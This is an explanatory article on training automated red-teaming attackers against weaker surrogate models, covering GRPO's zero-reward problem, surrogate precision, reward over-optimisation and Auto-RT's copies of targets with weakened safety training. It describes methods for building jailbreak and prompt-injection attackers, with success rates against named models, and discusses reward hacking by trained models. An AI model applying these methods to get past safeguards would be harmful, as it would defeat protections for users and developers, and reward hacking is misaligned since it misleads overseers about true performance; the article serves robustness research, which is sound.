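# Training attacks on weaker models: when surrogate rewards predict success against the real target and when they mislead

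## Why attackers are trained on weaker models

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find its weaknesses, so that its developers can fix them before someone else exploits them. In automated red teaming, a program writes the attacks, usually a second language model that improves with training. This attacker learns from its successes, and it may not have any against a well-defended model. Developers therefore often do some or all of the training against a weaker model, called the surrogate, instead of the target, which is the model whose robustness they want to test. The amount of skill that carries over from surrogate to target varies from almost all to none.

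Most of the research concerns two kinds of attack. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, define a jailbreak as making a model produce output that violates its safety or policy rules. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. Mohammedalamen and colleagues credit Perez and colleagues (2022) with one of the first attackers to use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company has since trained its internal attacker with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs. In a replica of a public prompt-injection contest, that attacker beat GPT-5.1 in 84%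 of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

### The training loop

One round of training has four steps. The attacker receives a goal and writes an attempt, the prompt p. The target M reads it and returns a response y = M(p) or, if it is an agent with access to tools, acts. A judge R scores the attempt by what the target did. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker to make high-scoring attempts more likely, looking for the attacker with the highest expected score. The notation and objective come from *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The target usually stays fixed throughout, but OpenAI trained the defending models alongside GPT-Red.

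The judge can be a simple rule or another model. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that awards 1 if the target called the tool the attacker wanted with the right parameters, and 0 otherwise. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with a written rubric for each goal. Either kind of judge can make mistakes, and the attacker learns from those too. *Learning to Inject* (2026) scores an injection only once it is complete, so a failed attempt doesn't show which part nearly worked.

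The attack success rate on a single attempt, ASR@1, is the share of all attempts that succeed. ASR@10 is the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an attacker with an ASR@1 of 18.3% and an ASR@10 of 45.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, on a benchmark of 560 injection cases. If every case had the same 18.3% chance per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed in about 87% of cases. The actual figure is lower because the attacker succeeds repeatedly on some cases and fails all ten attempts on more than half. The training reward corresponds to ASR@1, but ASR@10 is more relevant when an adversary can keep trying.

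### When every attempt fails

Several recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For one goal, the attacker writes a group of attempts, and attempt i earns a reward r_i. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts like those with a positive advantage more likely and attempts like those with a negative advantage less likely. Wen and colleagues chose GRPO partly because the main alternative, PPO, needs an extra model to predict future rewards, and they describe that model as often unstable and compute-intensive to train.

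Take a group of eight attempts, the size that Wen and colleagues use, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

With no successes every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give the attacker no direction in which to change. A single success alters this at once. Its advantage is seven times the size of each failure's, and the update pushes firmly towards whatever that attempt did. (Eight successes teach as little as none, and how often a group contains both outcomes depends on the success rate and the group size.)

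*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning outside red teaming, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The model could not do the task at all, so every attempt in every group scored zero. Attackers face the same problem. Wen and colleagues found that plain GRPO reached about 60% ASR against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an undefended open model, but close to zero against commercial or specially defended models, even after long training.

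A better training algorithm can help when successes are rare, but may not when there are none. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model whose developers fine-tuned it to ignore injected instructions. Plain GRPO averaged 5% ASR@1 over 13 benchmarks because the attacker settled on the few phrasings that had worked and stopped exploring. Adding a bonus for varied output while rewards were low, and giving extra weight to the scarce successes, raised the average to 87%. For *Climbing the Hill*, an overlapping team ran the same improved algorithm directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and it scored 0% on both measures. Without any successes, the extra weight has no effect, and the bonus for variety helps only if the attacker happens to find one.

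Giving failed attacks partial credit is the obvious alternative to training on a weaker model, but it has had mixed results. Padmakumar and colleagues give a small reward to failed attacks that are well formed, but eight well-formed failures still get the same reward. When Wen and colleagues added a separate reward for correct format, the attacker perfected the format and attacked badly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a similar drift in *Auto-RT*. When almost all of a safer target's replies are marked "safe", training shifts towards side conditions such as variety. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried a graded score, which measures how similar the target's reply is to a reference answer to the harmful request. It beat the all-or-nothing reward on Llama-3.2-1B (36.8% ASR against 32.4%) but lost on Qwen3-4B (46.4% against 63.1%). They guess that graded scores help most where refusals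 are frequent. The graded score won in every test with added safety filters, which fits this guess. However, Qwen3-4B had resisted unmodified harmful prompts better than one of the Llama models, which fits it less well.

The clearest evidence that easier practice helps comes from a puzzle unrelated to attacks. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded at first, and four training methods left its success rate at zero, although three of them were designed to improve credit for intermediate steps or to encourage varied answers. When the training data also included an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes each, the model learned to solve the hard graphs with no change to the algorithm. But the choice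 of easy graphs mattered. After practice on graphs with two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the hard graph before answering, and it kept failing. An attacker can plausibly learn a similar habit from a surrogate, one that works only against that surrogate.

Attackers also use surrogates because training against the real target can be too expensive or get them banned. Wen and colleagues note that training takes so many queries that a model's provider could ban the attacker, and they suggest screening attempts on local surrogates. *Climbing the Hill* reports that training against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model of its family, was too expensive.

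### Two meanings of "weaker"

A weaker model may be less robust, meaning easier to attack, or less capable, meaning worse at tasks. Only lower robustness solves the zero-reward problem, and a less capable model is not always less robust. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), injections compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. On those figures, an attacker that practised on GPT-5-Nano because it is less capable would succeed about a third as often as it would against GPT-5.

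Some attacks fail partly because the agent is not capable enough to carry them out. Many injections require it to pick the right tool and fill in valid details, which weak agents also struggle to do for their users. OpenAI notes of its own evaluations that a model that does less is "naturally harder to attack", which is not useful robustness. Its technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), therefore measures excessive refusal alongside resistance to injections. *INFUSE* reports an extreme case, in which Claude-Sonnet-4.6 looks very safe at 3.2% only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

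Across many models, capability and robustness are only loosely related. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, found a negative correlation between science exam scores and attack success, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, also found little consistent relation between capability and robustness.

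Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that, across more than 600 attacker-target pairs, jailbreak success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This seems to conflict with the results of the public competitions, but the settings differ. The study measured the gap between two language models, whereas people wrote the attacks in the competitions, and a jailbreak does not require the target to carry out a chain of tool calls. A less capable surrogate may well be easier for a small attacker to jailbreak. For injections against agents, it is safer to measure the surrogate's robustness directly than to infer it from the surrogate's size.

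### Where a surrogate comes from and when it is used

Developers can get a weaker model in three main ways. They can weaken the target's own safety training, as Liu and colleagues do by fine-tuning it on harmful responses. This produces a degraded copy that is less robust than the target but about as capable, if the fine-tuning does no other damage. They can also give the target less computation, for instance by lowering its reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. This makes the model less capable, but developers need to check whether it also becomes less robust. In *Climbing the Hill*, one attacker did only slightly better against GPT-5.6-Terra at low effort than at high effort. Finally, they can use a different model, which may differ from the target in capability, robustness and specific weaknesses. Someone who can't fine-tune the target or change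 its settings has only this last option.

An attacker can train on the surrogate before the target, alongside it or instead of it. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker trains against one model until it is good enough to move to a more robust one. Wen and colleagues train on both at once. An attempt that beats both models earns 1, one that beats only the target earns α, one that beats only the surrogate earns 1 − α, and one that beats neither earns 0. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses this method to test a defence, weights the target and the surrogate 3:1, equivalent to α = 0.75. A group of attempts that all fail against the target can now contain unequal rewards, so training can start, though at first the attacker learns only to beat the surrogate. With GPT-4o as the target, an attacker trained only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0%, and one trained on both models scored 98%.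 A year later the same method scored 0% against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra.

In some runs, Padmakumar and colleagues train the attacker only on a surrogate, never on the target. They train it against one of three open models and test it on two, so some pairings test the attacker on a model it was not trained against. OpenAI did a similar test without further training, using GPT-Red to attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated agent, then used them on the live one and achieved all three of its goals. The simulation closely mirrored the live agent, whereas most surrogates are less similar to their targets.

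### What a surrogate result can support

People use success on a surrogate to back three different claims about the target, and the evidence that each one needs is different.

The narrowest claim is that a particular attack works on the target. Success on the surrogate is a reason to try the attack on the target, and that trial shows whether the claim is true. The two results can differ widely. An attacker that Wen and colleagues trained only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded in 100% of test cases against that model, 43% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, 13% against Claude-4-Sonnet and none against GPT-5.

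An attacker needs a much lower success rate to be ready to train on the target than to be useful against it, because GRPO needs only an occasional success. The relevant measure is the pre-stage success rate, which is the attacker's success rate against the next target before training on that target begins. In *Climbing the Hill*, an attacker that had just trained on GPT-5.6-Luna was nearly useless against GPT-5.6-Terra, with an ASR@1 of 1.9% and an ASR@10 of 6.1% on 180 training cases. Further training on GPT-5.6-Terra raised its ASR@10 on those cases to 58.3%.

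The broadest claim is about whether the target is robust. One confirmed success proves that the target has a weakness, but any number of failures may reflect only a poor attacker. On the same 180 cases, an attacker that had practised only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra. *Climbing the Hill* warns against reading this as a success probability of zero. The other attacker reached 58.3%, so it would have been wrong to call the target robust.

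## How a rising surrogate reward can accompany falling success on the target

Training against a surrogate makes the attacker better at beating the surrogate, but it also changes which attacks the attacker uses. If the attacker shifts toward attacks that beat the surrogate but work less often on the target, success on the target can fall while the surrogate reward rises, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

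### The arithmetic

Let W mean that an attempt succeeds on the surrogate, and T that the same attempt succeeds on the target. Every attempt that beats the target either beats the surrogate too or doesn't, so P(T) = P(T and W) + P(T and not W). Writing each part as a product gives

P(T) = P(W) P(T | W) + P(not W) P(T | not W)

where the bar means "given that". P(T | W) is the surrogate precision, the share of attacks successful on the surrogate that also succeed on the target. Training only on the surrogate rewards a higher P(W), whatever happens to the other terms.

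Surrogate training is easiest to justify under containment, the assumption that every attack that works on the target also works on the surrogate, or P(T | not W) = 0. The second term is then zero, so P(T) = P(W) P(T | W). In *Auto-RT*, Liu and colleagues assume containment for their degraded copies, although they found that it held only in most cases. They use a measure of its failures to choose among the copies.

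Under containment, every attack that beats the target also beats the surrogate, so P(T) can't exceed P(W). Precision can still be low, because the attacks that beat the target may be a tiny share of those that beat the surrogate. For example, if every attack beats the surrogate, containment holds, and precision equals the attacker's success rate on the target, however low that is.

Here is an invented example in which containment holds throughout. The counts are per 10,000 attempts.

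| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that beat the surrogate | 2,000 (20%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Surrogate precision | 5% | 0.1% |
| Attempts that beat the target | 100 (1%) | 9 (0.09%) |

Surrogate success has risen 4.5-fold and precision has fallen 50-fold, so target success is about an eleventh of what it was. It would have stayed level if precision had fallen only to about 1.1%. Surrogate success started at 20%, so it can grow at most fivefold, while precision can fall to zero.

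The loss would also hurt any later training on the target. GRPO needs at least one success in a group of attempts to start learning, and the surrogate training cut the chance of that on the target from 7.7% to 0.7% for a group of eight.

### Why surrogate precision changes

The 5% in the example describes the untrained attacker's attempts. The trained attacker writes different ones, so the figure may not apply to them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises the same problem for models that score chatbot answers. Their accuracy on a benchmark's answers can be a poor guide to their accuracy on the answers that the chatbot produces during training.

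If training had multiplied the probability of every surrogate-beating attempt by the same factor, precision would have stayed at 5% and target success would have risen to 4.5%. Precision falls when some of those attempts grow faster than others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such shifts with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For a fixed trait of a model's outputs, one training step changes the average level of the trait by

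Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an output shows the trait and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Take "beats the target" as the trait, so that s is 1 or 0. Target success then rises only if training boosts the target-beating attempts by more than the average attempt. The same bookkeeping gives the new precision:

new precision = old precision × (mean ω of attempts that beat both models) / (mean ω of all attempts that beat the surrogate)

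Attacks that beat only the surrogate can increase faster than attacks that beat both models, even though both receive the same surrogate reward, partly because training favours whatever is already common. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified model in which the score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the output's advantage. If two attacks have the same positive advantage, the score of the more common one grows faster. So if the surrogate-only attacks are a few phrasings that the attacker uses often, and the attacks that beat both models are scattered among rare phrasings, the share of surrogate successes that also beat the target will fall. Reliability may also matter, because an attack that beats the surrogate nine times in ten gets more reward on average than one that beats it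 half the time, and the most reliable attacks may be those that exploit a quirk of the surrogate.

Soubki and colleagues also show that training can reinforce a habit because it happened to accompany reward. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included another person's suggested answer. Only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. Habits that an attacker picks up this way from a surrogate might even make its attacks less successful against the target.

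The theory also implies that training won't help an attacker if none of its attempts would beat the target, because training only shifts probability among those attempts. In a further simulation, a trait that no output showed could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

### Three separate failures

In the invented example, the whole problem comes from attacks that work only on the surrogate, which grow from 1,900 to 8,991 of the 10,000 attempts and each earn full reward. An obvious remedy is to lower their reward, and the mixed rewards that Wen and colleagues use give such attacks only partial credit. Partial credit can still leave the attacker stuck. Shang and colleagues prove that outputs with a middling reward can stall training for an arbitrarily long time if they start out much more likely than the best outputs. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-1.7B to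 satisfy two constraints in the same answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half credit for each could leave the model satisfying only that one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In other cases half credit worked and the stricter reward failed, as the stricter reward would for an attacker with no successes on the target.

Attacks that work only on the target are failures of containment, and an attacker trained on the surrogate alone never gets any reward for them. Under GRPO, if another attempt in the group beats the surrogate, the target-only attack gets a negative advantage and training makes it rarer. If we change the invented example so that 1% of the attempts that fail on the surrogate would beat the target, both before and after training, target success falls from 1.8% to 0.19%. Nearly half of the initial 1.8% comes from attempts that earn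 no reward. Shang and colleagues find that an undeservedly low reward is usually harmless, because training mostly ignores low-reward outputs, but they make an exception for outputs with the highest true reward. When the true reward is success or failure on the target, that exception covers every target-only attack.

A third problem arises when the surrogate score is graded, such as a judge's rating or the share of repeated tries that succeed. The score can track target success well on average and still fail among the highest-scoring attacks, which are the ones that training selects. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a simple version for best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and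 standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a larger n helps at first and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, this happens at about 3,000 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3 instead, it happens at about 260. A check on a few dozen attacks would miss it in both cases.

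Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 learned scoring models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. Some of these failures were large. With one scoring model, the best-scored of 32 programs was 17 percentage points less likely to be correct than one picked at random. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measurement of the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of answers sampled would help, so a check on average quality is still worth having. But Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating beyond the number of answers tested, and reinforcement learning can optimize for the score much more strongly than picking the best of 32 answers does.

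In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated what happens as stronger optimization pressure moves a model away from its starting point. When a score ranked the best answers in reverse order, results looked acceptable near the starting point but collapsed as the model moved further away. When the score ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly and misjudged the rest, results soon came close to the best achievable.

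### Over-optimisation of reward models

Most of the evidence on over-optimisation comes from reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to score a chatbot in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to score highly on each proxy and tracked its gold score.

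The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The coefficient α was about the same for proxies of every size, but β shrank smoothly as they grew, so a larger proxy could withstand more training before the gold score turned down. Data mattered as well: proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early.

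Gao and colleagues argue that well-behaved random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. With such noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but both would keep rising. They attribute the fall mostly to training pushing the answers away from the kind the proxy learned to judge.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this shift into its definition of reward hacking. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, meaning the model or program before training on the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when that training leaves the true reward lower than at the start. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic flowed freely on the motorway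 while everyone on the ramps was stuck. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. It also fell below the starting level in the other four settings, including an insulin-dosing simulation, where it went from −72,600 to −599,000.

The invented attacker fits this definition. The correlation between success on the surrogate and success on the target is 0.20 for its original attempts and 0.01 for its later ones. Containment guarantees a positive correlation if the attacker sometimes beats the target and sometimes fails on the surrogate, so finding one is not very reassuring.

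Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what happens to the true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a related one:

change in true reward ≥ r G − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²)

Here r is the correlation at the start and G is the gain in proxy reward. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, and χ² is another measure of how far behaviour has moved. If the invented attacker's attempts are sorted into those that beat both models, only the surrogate, or neither, the right-hand side is −0.091 standard deviations, or −0.91 percentage points, which is exactly the fall from 1% to 0.09%. The example is therefore the worst outcome possible with a starting correlation of 0.20, that gain and that much movement. The bound doesn't cover behaviour that the starting policy never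 showed. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad there.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, comes closest to measuring falling precision directly. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three stronger models judged the same answers on the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. The share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply, but those from the stronger models rose much less and levelled off. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

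The kinds of grading error hardly changed during training. The model triggered more of the mistakes the grader was already making, as one would expect if training mainly shifts probability towards outputs that the grader already misjudged.

Success on the target can fall without first rising to a peak, unlike in Gao and colleagues' results. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. The proxy had almost no correlation with the truth during training, so it was a bad proxy throughout rather than a good one that broke down. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists several other possible curves, including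 steady improvement and a fall followed by a recovery. A developer who waits for success on the target to peak may find that it was falling from the start.

### From reward models to surrogate targets

The decomposition and the Price equation apply to a surrogate target as well as to a reward model, because neither depends on where the score comes from. So in both settings, precision can fall and an estimate from early attempts goes out of date.

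Gao and colleagues' curves are harder to apply here. Their proxies learned from the gold model's labels, so more data or parameters brought them closer to it. A surrogate from another developer usually hasn't been trained to imitate the target, so there is no reason to expect a larger one to have higher precision. A degraded copy starts from the target's weights, which should help, but its makers have deliberately changed the behaviour being tested. The values of α and β from reward models are therefore no guide to how long to train an attacker.

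Another difference is that a reward model makes a mistake when it overrates a bad answer, whereas an attack that beats only the surrogate did make the surrogate misbehave, so even a perfect judge would reward it. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced the reward-model problem with a better grader. The closest equivalent here is a surrogate whose resistance to attacks is more like the target's. But the attacker will beat such a surrogate less often, so the sparse reward that made a surrogate necessary may return.

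Keeping the trained model close to its starting point is another remedy, but it suits chatbots better than attackers because a chatbot is already useful before this training. An attacker that never beats the target has to change a great deal, and a strong penalty on change would keep it useless. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, but such an attacker's success rate is already zero and cannot fall. Against a robust target, over-optimisation is more likely to appear as a surrogate reward that rises while success on the target stays at zero, as with the attacker that trained against GPT-5-nano and never beat GPT-5.6-Terra.

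The true reward is often easier to observe when training attackers than when training chatbots. Human preferences are slow and expensive to collect, whereas a developer with access to the target can replay recent surrogate successes on it and count how many work. The number of replays needed depends on the precision, which is the share of surrogate successes that also work on the target. At 5% precision, 59 independent surrogate successes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one transfer. At 0.1%, it takes about 3,000, so if a few hundred attacks produce no transfer, the precision could be either low or zero.

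## Copies of the target with weakened safety training

Fine-tuning the target on harmful requests paired with compliant answers produces a degraded copy, which should share more of the target's weaknesses than an unrelated model would. The amount of fine-tuning controls how much less robust the copy becomes, and a little can be enough. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used only 100 examples.

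Auto-RT, from January 2025, scores each attempt on both the target and a degraded copy. Jailbreak-R1, from June 2025, trains the attacker on three copies in turn and never on the target. Auto-RT presents better evidence that the copies helped.

### How Auto-RT scores an attack

Auto-RT searches for strategies, which are general instructions for rewording a harmful request. One instance of Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, writes the strategies, and another applies them to particular requests. Liu and colleagues train only the strategy writer, using PPO. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judges the replies.

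Before sending a reworded request to the target, Auto-RT checks that the strategy differs enough from earlier ones and that the request has kept its meaning. If either check fails, Auto-RT ends the attempt and applies a penalty. Liu and colleagues added this early termination to stop the attacker from shifting its focus to these side conditions when successful attacks are rare.

Attempts that pass both checks go to the target and the degraded copy. An attempt earns 0 if the copy resists, 1 if it beats only the copy and 2 if it beats both. Liu and colleagues start from a sum that gives one point for each model beaten, and reach this rule by assuming containment, meaning that any attack that beats the target also beats the copy. The sum and the rule differ only for attacks that violate this assumption, which earn 1 under the sum and 0 under the rule. The rule lets a developer save queries by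 skipping the target whenever the copy resists.

As long as the attacker almost never succeeds against the target, nearly all of its reward comes from attacks on the copy. The copy therefore has to be weak enough that some attacks succeed and strong enough that others fail.

### When the better attacker earns less

Under containment, the average reward is P(W) + P(T), where W again means beating the surrogate and T means beating the target. An attacker that always beats the surrogate but never beats the target averages 1.0. An attacker that beats both models in 45% of its attempts and neither in the rest averages 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. The first attacker gets the higher average reward even though it is useless against the target.

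Giving target success more weight can reverse the order. If the reward is W + λT, the useless attacker still averages 1, while the useful one averages 0.45(1 + λ). The useful one comes out ahead when

0.45(1 + λ) > 1, which means λ > 0.55 / 0.45 ≈ 1.22

The weight λ must be larger when the target is harder to beat. If the useful attacker beats both models in a fraction b of its attempts, λ must exceed (1 − b)/b, which is about 5.7 when b is 15% and 99 when b is 1%. Auto-RT uses a weight of 1, which ranks the two attackers correctly only if b is above 50%. The mixed reward of Wen and colleagues, with α at 0.75, is equivalent to a λ of 3 and requires b to be above 25%.

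The example is harsh on the useful attacker, which beats the copy only when it also beats the target. If it beat the copy 80% of the time and the target 45% of the time, it would average a reward of 1.25 and win even at Auto-RT's weight. Misranking is a danger mainly when attacks that work on the target are not especially effective against the copy.

A very large λ wouldn't remove the early signal, since λ has no effect until an attempt beats the target. Once one does, however, a large λ can discourage attempts that beat only the copy. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight, one attempt beats both models, five beat only the copy and two beat neither. The average reward is (6 + λ)/8. With λ at 1, the average is 0.875, so training reinforces the five attempts that beat only the copy, which each receive a reward of 1. With λ above 2, the average exceeds 1 and training discourages them. This is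 desirable if the one success was real, but if it was luck or a judge's mistake, the attacker moves towards a fluke and away from what it had learned from the copy.

### Extra rewards that cannot change the ranking

Reward shaping is an old technique that adds rewards for progress towards a distant goal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards are certain to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

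In slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining points forever by going back and forth. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened. Their simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

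The solution is to make the learner pay back the bonus when it retreats. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s of the task. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The simplest case has no discounting (γ = 1) and a potential of 0 at the end. Over a whole attempt, each intermediate potential then appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start). Every route from the same start gets the same total, so the ranking of routes can't change. For the bicycle, a step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward gained, and going back and forth costs 2 points per loop.

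Auto-RT's extra reward can't be potential-based shaping. We can treat each attempt as a single step in which the attacker receives a request, writes an attack and gets a score. All attempts at the same request begin in the same state, so potential-based shaping would add the same amount to each. Auto-RT instead adds 1 to the attempts that succeed against the copy and 0 to the others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward lacks the potential-based structure and say this makes the choice of copy crucial.

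Without the guarantee, the added reward may or may not change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other kind of added reward can lead to worse behaviour in some problems. In Auto-RT, a strategy that beat both models on every request would earn the maximum reward of 2, so it would still be the best if it existed. The misranking appears when all the available strategies are imperfect, as they were in the experiments, where the top strategies beat the target less than 60% of the time on average, even for the easiest targets.

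Potential-based shaping wouldn't help an attacker that never succeeds, however. Klassen's slides show that it shifts the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the differences between actions don't change. If every attempt would fail against the target, those differences are all zero, with or without shaping. Shaping can still speed up learning in other tasks, and Ng, Harada and Russell report large reductions in training time. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, explains that a learner can get the same advantage by using the potential as its initial estimate of how good each state is, but GRPO keeps no such estimates. To learn from a surrogate before its first success on the target, an attacker needs a reward that is higher for some failed attempts than for others, and such a reward can misrank attackers.

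### Choosing how far to weaken the copy

Liu and colleagues fine-tune a series of copies of the target on increasing amounts of harmful data and choose among them with a measure called the First Inverse Rate (FIR). They send the same attack prompts to the target and every copy, and record whether each reply is harmful or safe. If the fine-tuning only lowers robustness, a prompt that gets a harmful reply from one model should also get one from every later copy. An inverse is a model that gives a harmful reply to a prompt when some later copy gives a safe one. The FIR of a copy is the share of prompts for which that copy is the first inverse in the series. They choose the last copy before the FIR rises sharply.

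The definition is ambiguous because requiring the copy's result to be "greater than any of the subsequent elements" could mean greater than at least one of them or greater than all of them. The two readings give different results for the following four invented prompts.

| Prompt | Target | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | First inverse ("at least one") | First inverse ("all") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
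| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Copy 2 | none |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |

On the "at least one" reading, the FIR jumps to 50% at Copy 2, so the developer would train on Copy 1, which only one of the four prompts beats. On the "all" reading, the FIR stays at zero through Copy 2 and reaches 25% at Copy 3, so the developer would train on Copy 2, which all four prompts beat.

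To test the measure, Liu and colleagues made six copies of each of six targets and trained attackers with each copy. The attackers did best against the target when trained with the last copy before the jump in FIR. Copies beyond that point were easier to attack, but training with them didn't improve results on the target. This is direct evidence that a less robust surrogate isn't always better. Liu and colleagues think that too much harmful data damages a copy's ability to generate text. Such a copy is less capable as well as less robust, and an attack on it may fail only because it can't produce a coherent harmful answer.

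The test supports FIR as a rough guide, but it covers only six targets, and Liu and colleagues set no threshold for a sharp rise. Inverses can also occur by chance. If a prompt beats each of two neighbouring copies half the time, sampling one reply from each will give a 1 followed by a 0 a quarter of the time.

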